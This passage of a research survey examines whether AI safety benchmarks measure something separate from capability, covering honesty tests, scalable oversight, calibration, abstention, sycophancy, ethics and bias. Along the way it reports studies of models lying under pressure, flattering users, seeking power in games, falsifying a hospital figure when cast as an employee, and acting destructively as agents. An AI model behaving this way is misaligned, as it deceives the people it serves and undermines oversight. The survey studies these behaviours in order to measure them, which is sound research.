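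Of accuracy, calibration and honesty, only accuracy is plainly a capability. Ordinary knowledge tests already measure it, and every developer tries to improve it. A model that knows little can be well calibrated if it expresses its uncertainty, and honest if it reports what it believes, even when those beliefs are mistaken, while an expert model can lie. Hendrycks and Woodside recorded an objection to the honesty research of 2022, that researchers goaded models into lying in contrived situations.

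An imitative falsehood is not necessarily a lie. A base model that continues a document with a myth may be predicting what the writer would say next, without contradicting any belief of its own.

### MASK, a test of lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Several of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*. MASK contains 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that researchers can check for contamination. Each has a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about it. The test then works as follows:

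1. The model responds to the pressure prompt, which might involve writing a press statement or continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods.
2. The testers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each reply supports.
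4. A program compares the replies. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. If the belief contradicts the truth, it counts as inaccurate.

The labels are reasonably reliable. They matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples. When the testers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

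Among ten leading models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.873) but less honest (−0.599).

The negative figure probably exaggerates the decline in honesty. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of examples with a lie, and a model cannot lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If two models each lie on half of the examples where they have beliefs, a smaller model with beliefs on 60% of examples lies on 30% and scores 70%, while a larger one with beliefs on 90% lies on 45% and scores 55%. The larger model scores lower only because it has more beliefs to contradict. Larger models may also be better at playing the role a prompt assigns. MASK therefore supports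 the claim that scale alone does not make models honest, but it is weaker evidence that scale makes them dishonest.

Researchers were still using MASK in 2026, and their results suggest that developers' choices greatly affect how honest a model is. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model under test scored about 45% for honesty, similar to most of the other models compared, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a study built on MASK's method, in which honesty differed between model families even when size and accuracy were similar.

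However, a low honesty score does not show that a model is good at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game and found no statistically significant relationship.

Honesty can also change within a single model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it writes, which raised its MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a training method that halved the rate of lying in two reasoning models on questions not used in their training. A variant of the method also seemed to produce few lies in one of the models, but it had damaged the model rather than made it honest. About a third of that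 model's reasoning under pressure never finished, and about a tenth of its replies answered questions it had made up. A lower rate of lying is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless researchers also check that the model still works.

### GPQA, QuALITY and the dispute over scalable oversight

People can check a model's answer about cracked knuckles, but they may be unable to check the work of a model that knows far more than they do. Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise such models. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Another is to have a model criticise its own work so that people can find the errors.

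Oversight experiments need questions that have known answers but are hard for the supervisor. GPQA supplies graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and says that their difficulty should make realistic oversight experiments possible. QuALITY has questions about long passages. A researcher can let a strong model read the passage, withhold it from the judge, and see whether the judge can still learn the right answer.

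Ren and colleagues found capabilities correlations of 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, both higher than the average of 67.5% between two capability benchmarks. They concluded that GPQA and QuALITY are capability tests, and that many oversight methods are relabeled general methods for improving capability. They also observed that people increasingly used the term "oversight" for step-by-step feedback that improves models' mathematics. Their argument reflects a broader criticism that oversight is capabilities work for a later stage of AI, because once human labels are no longer good enough to train the best models, developers will need better feedback to keep improving them, whether or not they care about safety.

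The correlations are convincing as a description of the question sets, but they provide little evidence about oversight methods, because the strong model's score measures only its own knowledge. An oversight experiment uses the questions to measure how much the supervisor gains from the method, as in this made-up example.

| Experiment | Strong model alone | Supervisor alone | Supervisor using the method | Supervisor's gain |
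|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Stronger model, same method | 90% | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Same model, better method | 80% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

A developer who reported only the strong model's score would show progress in the second experiment and none in the third, although only the third improved oversight. The hard questions are a testbed here, and we cannot tell from the correlation between capability and the strong model's score whether the supervisor's gain would also correlate with capability.

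Even the supervisor's gain is an incomplete measure of safety. A judge may do well because the strong model happens to be helpful, then fail when the model is deceptive. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes addressing this with the agent score difference, which measures how much a method favours a truthful agent over a deceptive one. This is much closer to measuring a distinct safety property than accuracy on GPQA is.

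Capability still affects the outcome of oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between two players of unequal ability and estimates the chance of success from each player's general capability. An oversight method may look better only because the supervisor is a newer model or is closer in capability to the model it supervises. A fair comparison would use the same two models for every method.

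The concern about capabilities externalities remains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could also improve the stronger one. A good oversight method would then fail the strictest form of the rule against advancing capabilities, even if it improved safety by far more than the default trend. Ren and colleagues mention tools that might serve some of the same purposes, such as lie detectors and programs that search code for hidden flaws. These would be easier to keep separate from training, but they have to remain reliable against a model more capable than their makers.

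Neither side has much evidence from practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), oversight methods have made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

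## Calibration metrics

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. The same definition applies to a language model that assigns a confidence to each answer. Good calibration helps people decide which of a model's answers to check. It need not improve as a model gains knowledge, although accuracy does. Whether a benchmark score shows this difference depends largely on the formula used to calculate it.

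### The Brier score and calibration error

Suppose a model gives *N* answers. Let *c*ᵢ be its confidence in answer *i*, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares averages instead of single answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

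RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*. Lower is better for both metrics.

The two are closely related. Take a bin in which the model always states confidence *c* and a share *a* of the answers is right. Each right answer adds (1 − *c*)² to the Brier score and each wrong one adds *c*², so the average for the bin is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = *a* − 2*ac* + *c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

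The first term, (*c* − *a*)², is the calibration term. Its average over all the bins is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, *a*(1 − *a*), is the refinement term, which does not contain the stated confidence. *Calibeating* (2022) explains refinement as the lowest Brier score a forecaster could reach by replacing each bin's stated confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

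Three made-up models show how much the refinement term matters.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence it always states | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and model C is overconfident by nine points, yet C's Brier score is less than half of B's. Even if C assigned 100% confidence to every answer, its score would rise only to 0.10, still well below B's. A developer could therefore replace B with C and report a large gain in "calibration", although calibration got worse.

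### Correlations with accuracy in 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) found the same effect in real models. It correlated each metric with accuracy on the same dataset, rather than with the capabilities score, and chose signs so that a positive correlation means more accurate models do better on the metric.

| Metric | Chat models (MMLU) | Image models (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
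| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

Their version of the Brier score averages the squared error over all *K* options in a multiple-choice question, which ties it to accuracy even more closely than the simpler version above. In the simpler version, a model that is right 10% of the time and always assigns 10% confidence scores 0.09, the same as model A. In theirs, with four options, a calibrated model that can only guess scores 0.188, while a calibrated model that assigns 90% to its choice and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.047.

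Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing different models and recommend RMS calibration error instead. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

They also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. The training that turns base models into chat models may therefore improve some safety properties while making calibration worse.

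The low correlations for calibration error are less secure than the high ones for the Brier score. Among chat models, the correlation for calibration error was 38.6% on medical exam questions and 47.9% on a test of physical common sense. The second figure is above the 40% threshold that Ren and colleagues use for "low". When they adjusted the models' confidence by tuning a temperature setting, the calibration error correlations on the three datasets fell to between −8.2% and 31.0%, while the Brier score correlations stayed above 96%.

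### The case for reporting both

A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence scores are useless for judging individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, so its right and wrong answers all get the same score. Three more made-up models are each right on 75% of questions. Models E and F get every question right in one half of the test and half of the questions right in the other.

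| Model | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 75% on everything | 0 | 0.188 |
| E | 100% on the half it always gets right, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.125 |
| F | 95% on the half it always gets right, 60% on the rest | 7.9 points | 0.131 |

Calibration error ranks F last, but most users would prefer F to D. They could catch all of F's mistakes by checking only the answers it gave with 60% confidence, while D's confidence levels don't help users find its mistakes. The Brier score ranks F well above D because it rewards discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

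Dropping the refinement term therefore removes some useful information along with the unwanted effect of accuracy. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses a finer split that keeps them apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

When the forecast is about whether an answer is right, uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy. It is 0.188 for D, E and F. Discrimination is 0 for D and 0.063 for E and F. Researchers who report all three parts of the Brier score can show whether a better score came from knowing more, from confidence that better matches accuracy or from spotting likely mistakes. Discrimination might rise with capability, so they would still have to check whether the two are correlated.

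Calibration error also depends on how answers are binned. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 80% confidence to an equal number it gets right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 20 percentage points if each confidence level has its own bin, but zero if all the answers share one bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 70%. If every answer has its own bin, the squared calibration error equals the Brier score, so it no longer measures calibration separately from accuracy.

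Researchers have no single standard for bin size. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stand by their claims, puts 50 answers in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs with 398 problems, uses a setting of 40. Bins this small make calibration estimates noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers, the share that are correct will typically differ from 70% by about 6.5 percentage points by chance.

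### Whether calibration now improves with capability

The 2024 results for language models used the probabilities that models assign to answer options. In much recent work, models instead state their confidence in words or numbers, which also works for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tests models on very hard academic questions and requires a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Every model in the original study was poorly calibrated, often giving wrong answers with high confidence.

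Calibration error has since fallen as accuracy has risen. In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 25.3% of questions right, with a calibration error of 50 points. On an autumn 2026 version of the leaderboard from Scale Labs, the top model got 54.8% right, with an error of 39 points. Across the 53 models with both figures on the later leaderboard, the rank correlation between accuracy and low calibration error is about 0.86.

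Calibration error can also fall because accuracy rises, without any improvement in self-knowledge. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 80 points when it is right 10% of the time and 40 points when it is right half the time. The two ends of the leaderboard fit this pattern. The top model would have its error of 39 points if it stated about 94% confidence on every question, and the bottom model, with 2.7% accuracy, would have its error of 89 points if it stated about 92%.

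*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence, which makes the cause easier to see. The study gave 12 leading models a set of chemistry questions and measured expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of squaring them. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
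|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 100.0% | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100.0% | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a "scaling law of miscalibration" and argue that more capability does not fix overconfidence. Most of the 12 models were overconfident, but the more accurate models were nearly always better calibrated, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and low calibration error.

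Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 show how this can happen automatically. If a model always claims to be certain (*c* = 1), its calibration error is 1 − *a*, the share of answers it gets wrong. Its Brier score is (1 − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), which is also 1 − *a*. Both metrics then measure only accuracy, so calibration error loses the advantage it had over the Brier score in 2024.

Stated confidence therefore matches accuracy better in more capable models, but partly because their accuracy has risen towards a confidence that was always high. Calibration still varies widely among models of similar accuracy. The four models with accuracy of 71% to 73% have calibration errors ranging from 0.080 to 0.278. On the later *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, two models each got about 46.5% of questions right, but one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. These differences are the best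 evidence here that calibration is still partly separate from capability.

Tests can exaggerate overconfidence. People who submitted questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to find ones that several leading models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident in its answers and gets 90% of them right. If researchers kept only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy would be 0% and its confidence would still be 90%, so it would appear to have a calibration error of 90 points. Newer models weren't used to choose the questions, so this effect should be smaller for them, which could account for some of the improvement over time. Wrong answer keys can also exaggerate overconfidence. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in the exam, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points.

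The share of wrong answers given with high confidence is another common statistic that can mislead in a similar way. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions with buried evidence, and reports that 72% of their 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80. This is a problem for anyone relying on the answers, but it does not by itself prove poor calibration, since all of model A's mistakes come with 90% confidence. The stronger evidence is that the models often claimed 90% to 100% confidence and were right much less often than that.

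### Training models to state their confidence

Zhang and colleagues trace some overconfidence to a training method called on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the correct solution. That information justifies the copy's confidence, but the model learns to be similarly confident even though it won't have the information when people use it.

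Their remedy is to have the model attempt each training question eight times, then train it to state its success rate as its confidence. If it succeeds on two attempts, the target is 25%. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using the chemistry questions. Accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary distillation (50.0% against 49.1%), while calibration error fell from 0.486 to 0.266. The chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 39% to 60%. But the method overcorrected, leaving average confidence at 38%, about 12 points below accuracy.

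*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that training a model's stated confidence greatly reduced confident mistakes without lowering reasoning accuracy. Results like these suggest that developers can improve calibration with little effect on capability, at least on the tasks tested.

### Abstention and hallucination

Sometimes a model should not give an answer. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram and does not mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and measured how often models declined to give a definite answer. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. More accurate models were better at abstaining on some datasets and worse on others.

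Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Allowing more reasoning generally improved accuracy but made abstention worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or before. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), however, cites work by Yoon and colleagues in which models trained to reason were better calibrated. Both findings could be true, since a model might judge its chances well on answerable questions and still fail to notice that a question has no answer.

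*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of hallucination, meaning plausible false statements, to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend that the main capability benchmarks stop penalising uncertainty. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the incentive to guess.

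*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, shows that models with the same accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined to answer most of the remaining 31%, whereas Gemma almost never declined. However, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which makes them less useful to someone who needs an answer.

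## Human preference, machine ethics and social bias benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far have an answer key. Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a wedding toast, have no single right answer, so developers often judge replies by whether people like them. Some people treat these ratings as a measure of alignment, since a model that gives people what they prefer seems to share their goals. Researchers built benchmarks for ethics and social bias to capture values that preference ratings could miss. Only some of these benchmarks correlate closely with capability, and the correlation can differ even between two halves of one dataset.

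### Human preference

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations with follow-up questions. An item in this style might ask the model for an email turning down a job offer, then ask it to cut the email to two sentences while keeping the thanks. Another language model grades the replies, using criteria designed to match people's preferences. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website type any request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

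Ren and colleagues found capabilities correlations of 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. The 12 ordinary benchmarks used to calculate the capabilities score correlate with it at 61.5% to 89.7%, even though each helps determine it. Both preference benchmarks therefore look like ordinary capability tests. Some of the best base models even beat many chat models on MT-Bench, despite having no training as helpful assistants.

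This is probably because people ask for things that take ability. Someone who wants to know why a spreadsheet formula fails will vote for the model that finds the mistake. Defenders of preference benchmarks reply that alignment is about "aimability", how readily people can direct a system towards a goal, rather than what the system can do. The distinction is sensible, but voters can't apply it, because they see only a worse reply, whether the model misunderstood the request, lacked the skill or was not inclined to help.

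Narrower tests of obedience correlate less with capability. IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as word limits, has a correlation of 57.8%. RuLES tests whether a model follows given rules during a conversation. Its correlation is 41.6% for the basic tests and 23.5% when the user's requests are unrelated to the rules.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what people like. In its experiment, 1,500 people made economic decisions, often after talking to a chatbot, without being told which model it used. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, and they were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with the user) lowered its usefulness rating by 0.07 points. Participants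 seem to have valued a better model more than extra agreement, although the two models differ in more than ability.

Voters may still reward some flattery. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between replies and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made a reply about 6% more likely to win. A model could therefore rise on a preference leaderboard while becoming less honest with its users.

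### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS tests whether a model's moral judgements about everyday situations match people's. In a made-up example, a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat and then goes away for the weekend without telling anyone. The model should label this as morally wrong.

MACHIAVELLI instead records what a model does as a character in text adventure games. For instance, the character might be able to win an election by publishing a rival's stolen letters, or campaign honestly and probably lose. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that labels on the games' scenes track ethical violations, harm to well-being, and power, which includes money and social influence.

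The sycophancy test begins with a description of the user. A made-up user might say that she is a retired teacher who has always voted for lower taxes, then ask whether the government should spend more or less. A sycophantic model recommends less spending to her and more spending to a user with the opposite views.

A fourth benchmark, Advanced AI Risk, contains questions about a model's own inclinations, such as whether it would accept being shut down. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models are safer on that measure.

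| Benchmark | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, harm to well-being | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | −46.1% | −54.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | −52.9% | 8.3% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Advanced AI Risk | −42.6% | −60.6% |

More capable models are better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they are no less likely to do it, at least in these tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be because ETHICS measures knowledge, or whether a model can recognise the right answer, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Larger models learn more about morality from their training text, as they do about chemistry, but a model that can recognise a wrong action may still take it.

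Ren and colleagues also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capabilities, and their results support the warning. IFEval tests what a model does, yet it has a clearly positive correlation. Ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI get worse with capability among chat models but show almost no trend among base models. The part of ETHICS on duties and excuses has a correlation of only 38.8%, just below the study's threshold for "low".

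The MACHIAVELLI results are also harder to interpret than they look. An agent that plays badly may gain little power because it fails at most things, so a better player can score as more power-seeking without being more inclined to seek power. The scores varied little across models, so weak and strong models behaved only slightly differently, however strongly the scores correlated with capability.

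In 2026, Desai and colleagues found much the same for ethical knowledge. They tested whether two benchmarks need separate ability estimates, and the average gain in predictive accuracy was 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. On this measure, ethics benchmarks are nearly indistinguishable from capability benchmarks. However, the only two ethics benchmarks tested were ETHICS and the part of MoralChoice that consists of dilemmas without a clear right answer.

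They also grouped the sycophancy and Advanced AI Risk tests with a test of dangerous knowledge, under the label "unsafe behaviour". This group correlated strongly and negatively with capability. After Desai and colleagues reversed the scores, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.016. A capability test can thus predict much of a model's result on these benchmarks, as it can for ETHICS, but a higher capability score predicts a worse result. Because the group includes dangerous knowledge, its average cannot show how much of the correlation is due to sycophancy.

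### Moral behaviour in newer models

Comparing a model's actions with its own judgements is a direct way to study the gap between knowledge and conduct. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a test with 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The state will pay a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus would save several jobs, including that of Dana, who enters the figures. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana and had to choose, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

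Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often in matching scenarios without the pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same Llama base model. Both Llama-based models started with the same pretrained knowledge, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them afterwards. This supports the claim that propensity can change separately from general knowledge more strongly than a correlation would, though only for small models choosing from a fixed list of actions.

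Both models with the gap acted on their own judgement more often when they first thought about the stakes, but thinking first did not always improve their behaviour. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who was not present, it still moved OLMo towards obeying the rule. A benchmark that scored only obedience would count this as an improvement.

Larger models have the same problem in some settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In simulated companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted. *SysAdmin* (2026), however, gave leading models system administration tasks with opportunities to gain unnecessary power, and an AI judge flagged power-seeking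 in only 1.82% of them. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the rate further.

### Sycophancy since 2024

The negative correlation for sycophancy agrees with earlier work. Perez and colleagues, who created the test, found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). If model size were still the main influence, sycophancy should have risen steeply as models improved.

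Sycophancy doesn't appear to have worsened since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no significant trend after 2024, with an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year. Capability may have stopped making sycophancy worse, or developers may have worked against it just hard enough to cancel the effect. A trend over time cannot distinguish these explanations.

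The wording of a test can also reverse its result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on personal choices such as what to call a cat. Some prompts were neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") and others invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The second wording made GPT-3.5 Turbo 4 percentage points more likely to agree, but GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely. Five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time changed in this direction.

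A developer could present this as a cure for sycophancy even though the same models gave in to other wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. A hesitant "maybe?" also drew much more agreement than "right?". Newer models seem to have learned to resist one kind of phrase without learning to ignore what the user wants to hear.

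Even the choice of neutral question affects the result. With one version, 81 of 106 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?", but with another, only 14 of 103 did. Parikh also could not separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

How readily a model agrees before it is pressured also affects how much it appears to give way. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model o3 gave way to pressure in 18.0% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%. GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that it had little room to agree more, so its lower figure does not show that it resisted better.

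Researchers also use "sycophancy" for behaviours that may have different causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 versions of open models through training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with later training did so. This result and the strong trend that Ren and colleagues found among base models can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because echoing a described user's views is different from abandoning an answer in an argument. Many researchers blame training on human preferences for sycophancy, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that papers often repeat this explanation without testing it.

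### Social bias

BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, has two versions of each question. In a made-up example, an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old both take a driving test, and the question is who failed. The ambiguous version gives no more information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds that the 25-year-old failed after driving through a red light and the 80-year-old passed. The right answer is then the 25-year-old, but a model that relies on a stereotype about older drivers may choose the 80-year-old.

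Three other benchmarks use different methods:

- **Winogender** tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" is the mechanic, but a model that assumes mechanics are men may choose the customer.
- **CrowS-Pairs** compares how probable a model finds two nearly identical sentences, such as "The old man couldn't use the printer" and "The young man couldn't use the printer". A model that usually prefers the stereotyped sentence gets a worse score.
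- **Discrim-Eval** describes a decision, such as whether to approve a small business loan, and changes only the applicant's age, gender or race. The score depends on how much the model's willingness to say yes changes.

| Benchmark | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| Winogender | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 14.1% |
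| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% | 30.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that bias benchmarks are generally hard to use for safetywashing, except for disambiguated BBQ and Winogender. The high correlations for these two make sense because both tests have a right answer that a careful reader can find in the text. The other three correlations are much less certain. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, the approximate 95% interval for ambiguous BBQ would run from −66% to 2%. Two of the three change sign between base and chat models, which could be due to later training or chance.

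The Discrim-Eval figure also depends on Ren and colleagues' decision to score each model by its largest gap for any group. When groups are scored separately, the correlations with capability among chat models range from −43.2%, for applicants under 60 compared with those aged 60, to 34.2%, for non-binary applicants compared with men. A researcher who looked only at age could have reported that discrimination gets worse with capability.

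### How one dataset gives opposite verdicts

BBQ has two versions, one that tests whether a model answers correctly when the passage contains the evidence, and one that tests whether it avoids guessing when the evidence is missing. A separate bias score measures whether the model's answers follow stereotypes. Three made-up models show how results on these measures can differ.

| Made-up model | Correct, ambiguous | Correct, disambiguated | Average accuracy | Share of its ambiguous-question guesses that fit the stereotype |
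|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Reads well but jumps to conclusions | 40% | 95% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Reads less well but is cautious | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 60% |

The model that answers without enough evidence scores highest on disambiguated questions and shows the strongest stereotyping. The cautious model has the highest average accuracy. The random guesser makes the least stereotyped guesses, although it has no understanding of the questions. A developer could call any of the three the least biased by choosing which column to report.

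Desai and colleagues averaged BBQ accuracy over the two versions and compared how closely it correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. Their relabelling statistic is its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, minus its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The statistic was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other measures of bias. It was 0.12 for models released before October 2024 and 0.18 for later ones, so the problem persists in newer models.

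This is partly because a model that names the 80-year-old without evidence may be prejudiced, or it may have reasoned badly. As models reason better, the second kind of mistake becomes rarer, so accuracy rises even if their prejudices stay the same.

Companies rely on this measure. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. BBQ includes those questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, not as a measure of bias by themselves.

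A fairness test in the DecodingTrust collection has nearly the opposite fault. The model reads a description of a person, including their education, race and gender, and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score is the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women in the data earn that much, a model that gets every prediction right has a gap of 10 percentage points, while a model that guesses at random has a gap of about zero and looks fairer.

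Desai and colleagues found that this score tracked knowledge more than bias, with a relabelling statistic of 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), and that models with more knowledge tended to score lower. They suggest that models which know more about real inequality reproduce it in their predictions. This may be harmful if a bank uses the predictions to decide who gets a loan. But a developer could improve the score by making the model worse at the task, which would not be progress in safety.

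### What low and high correlations leave open

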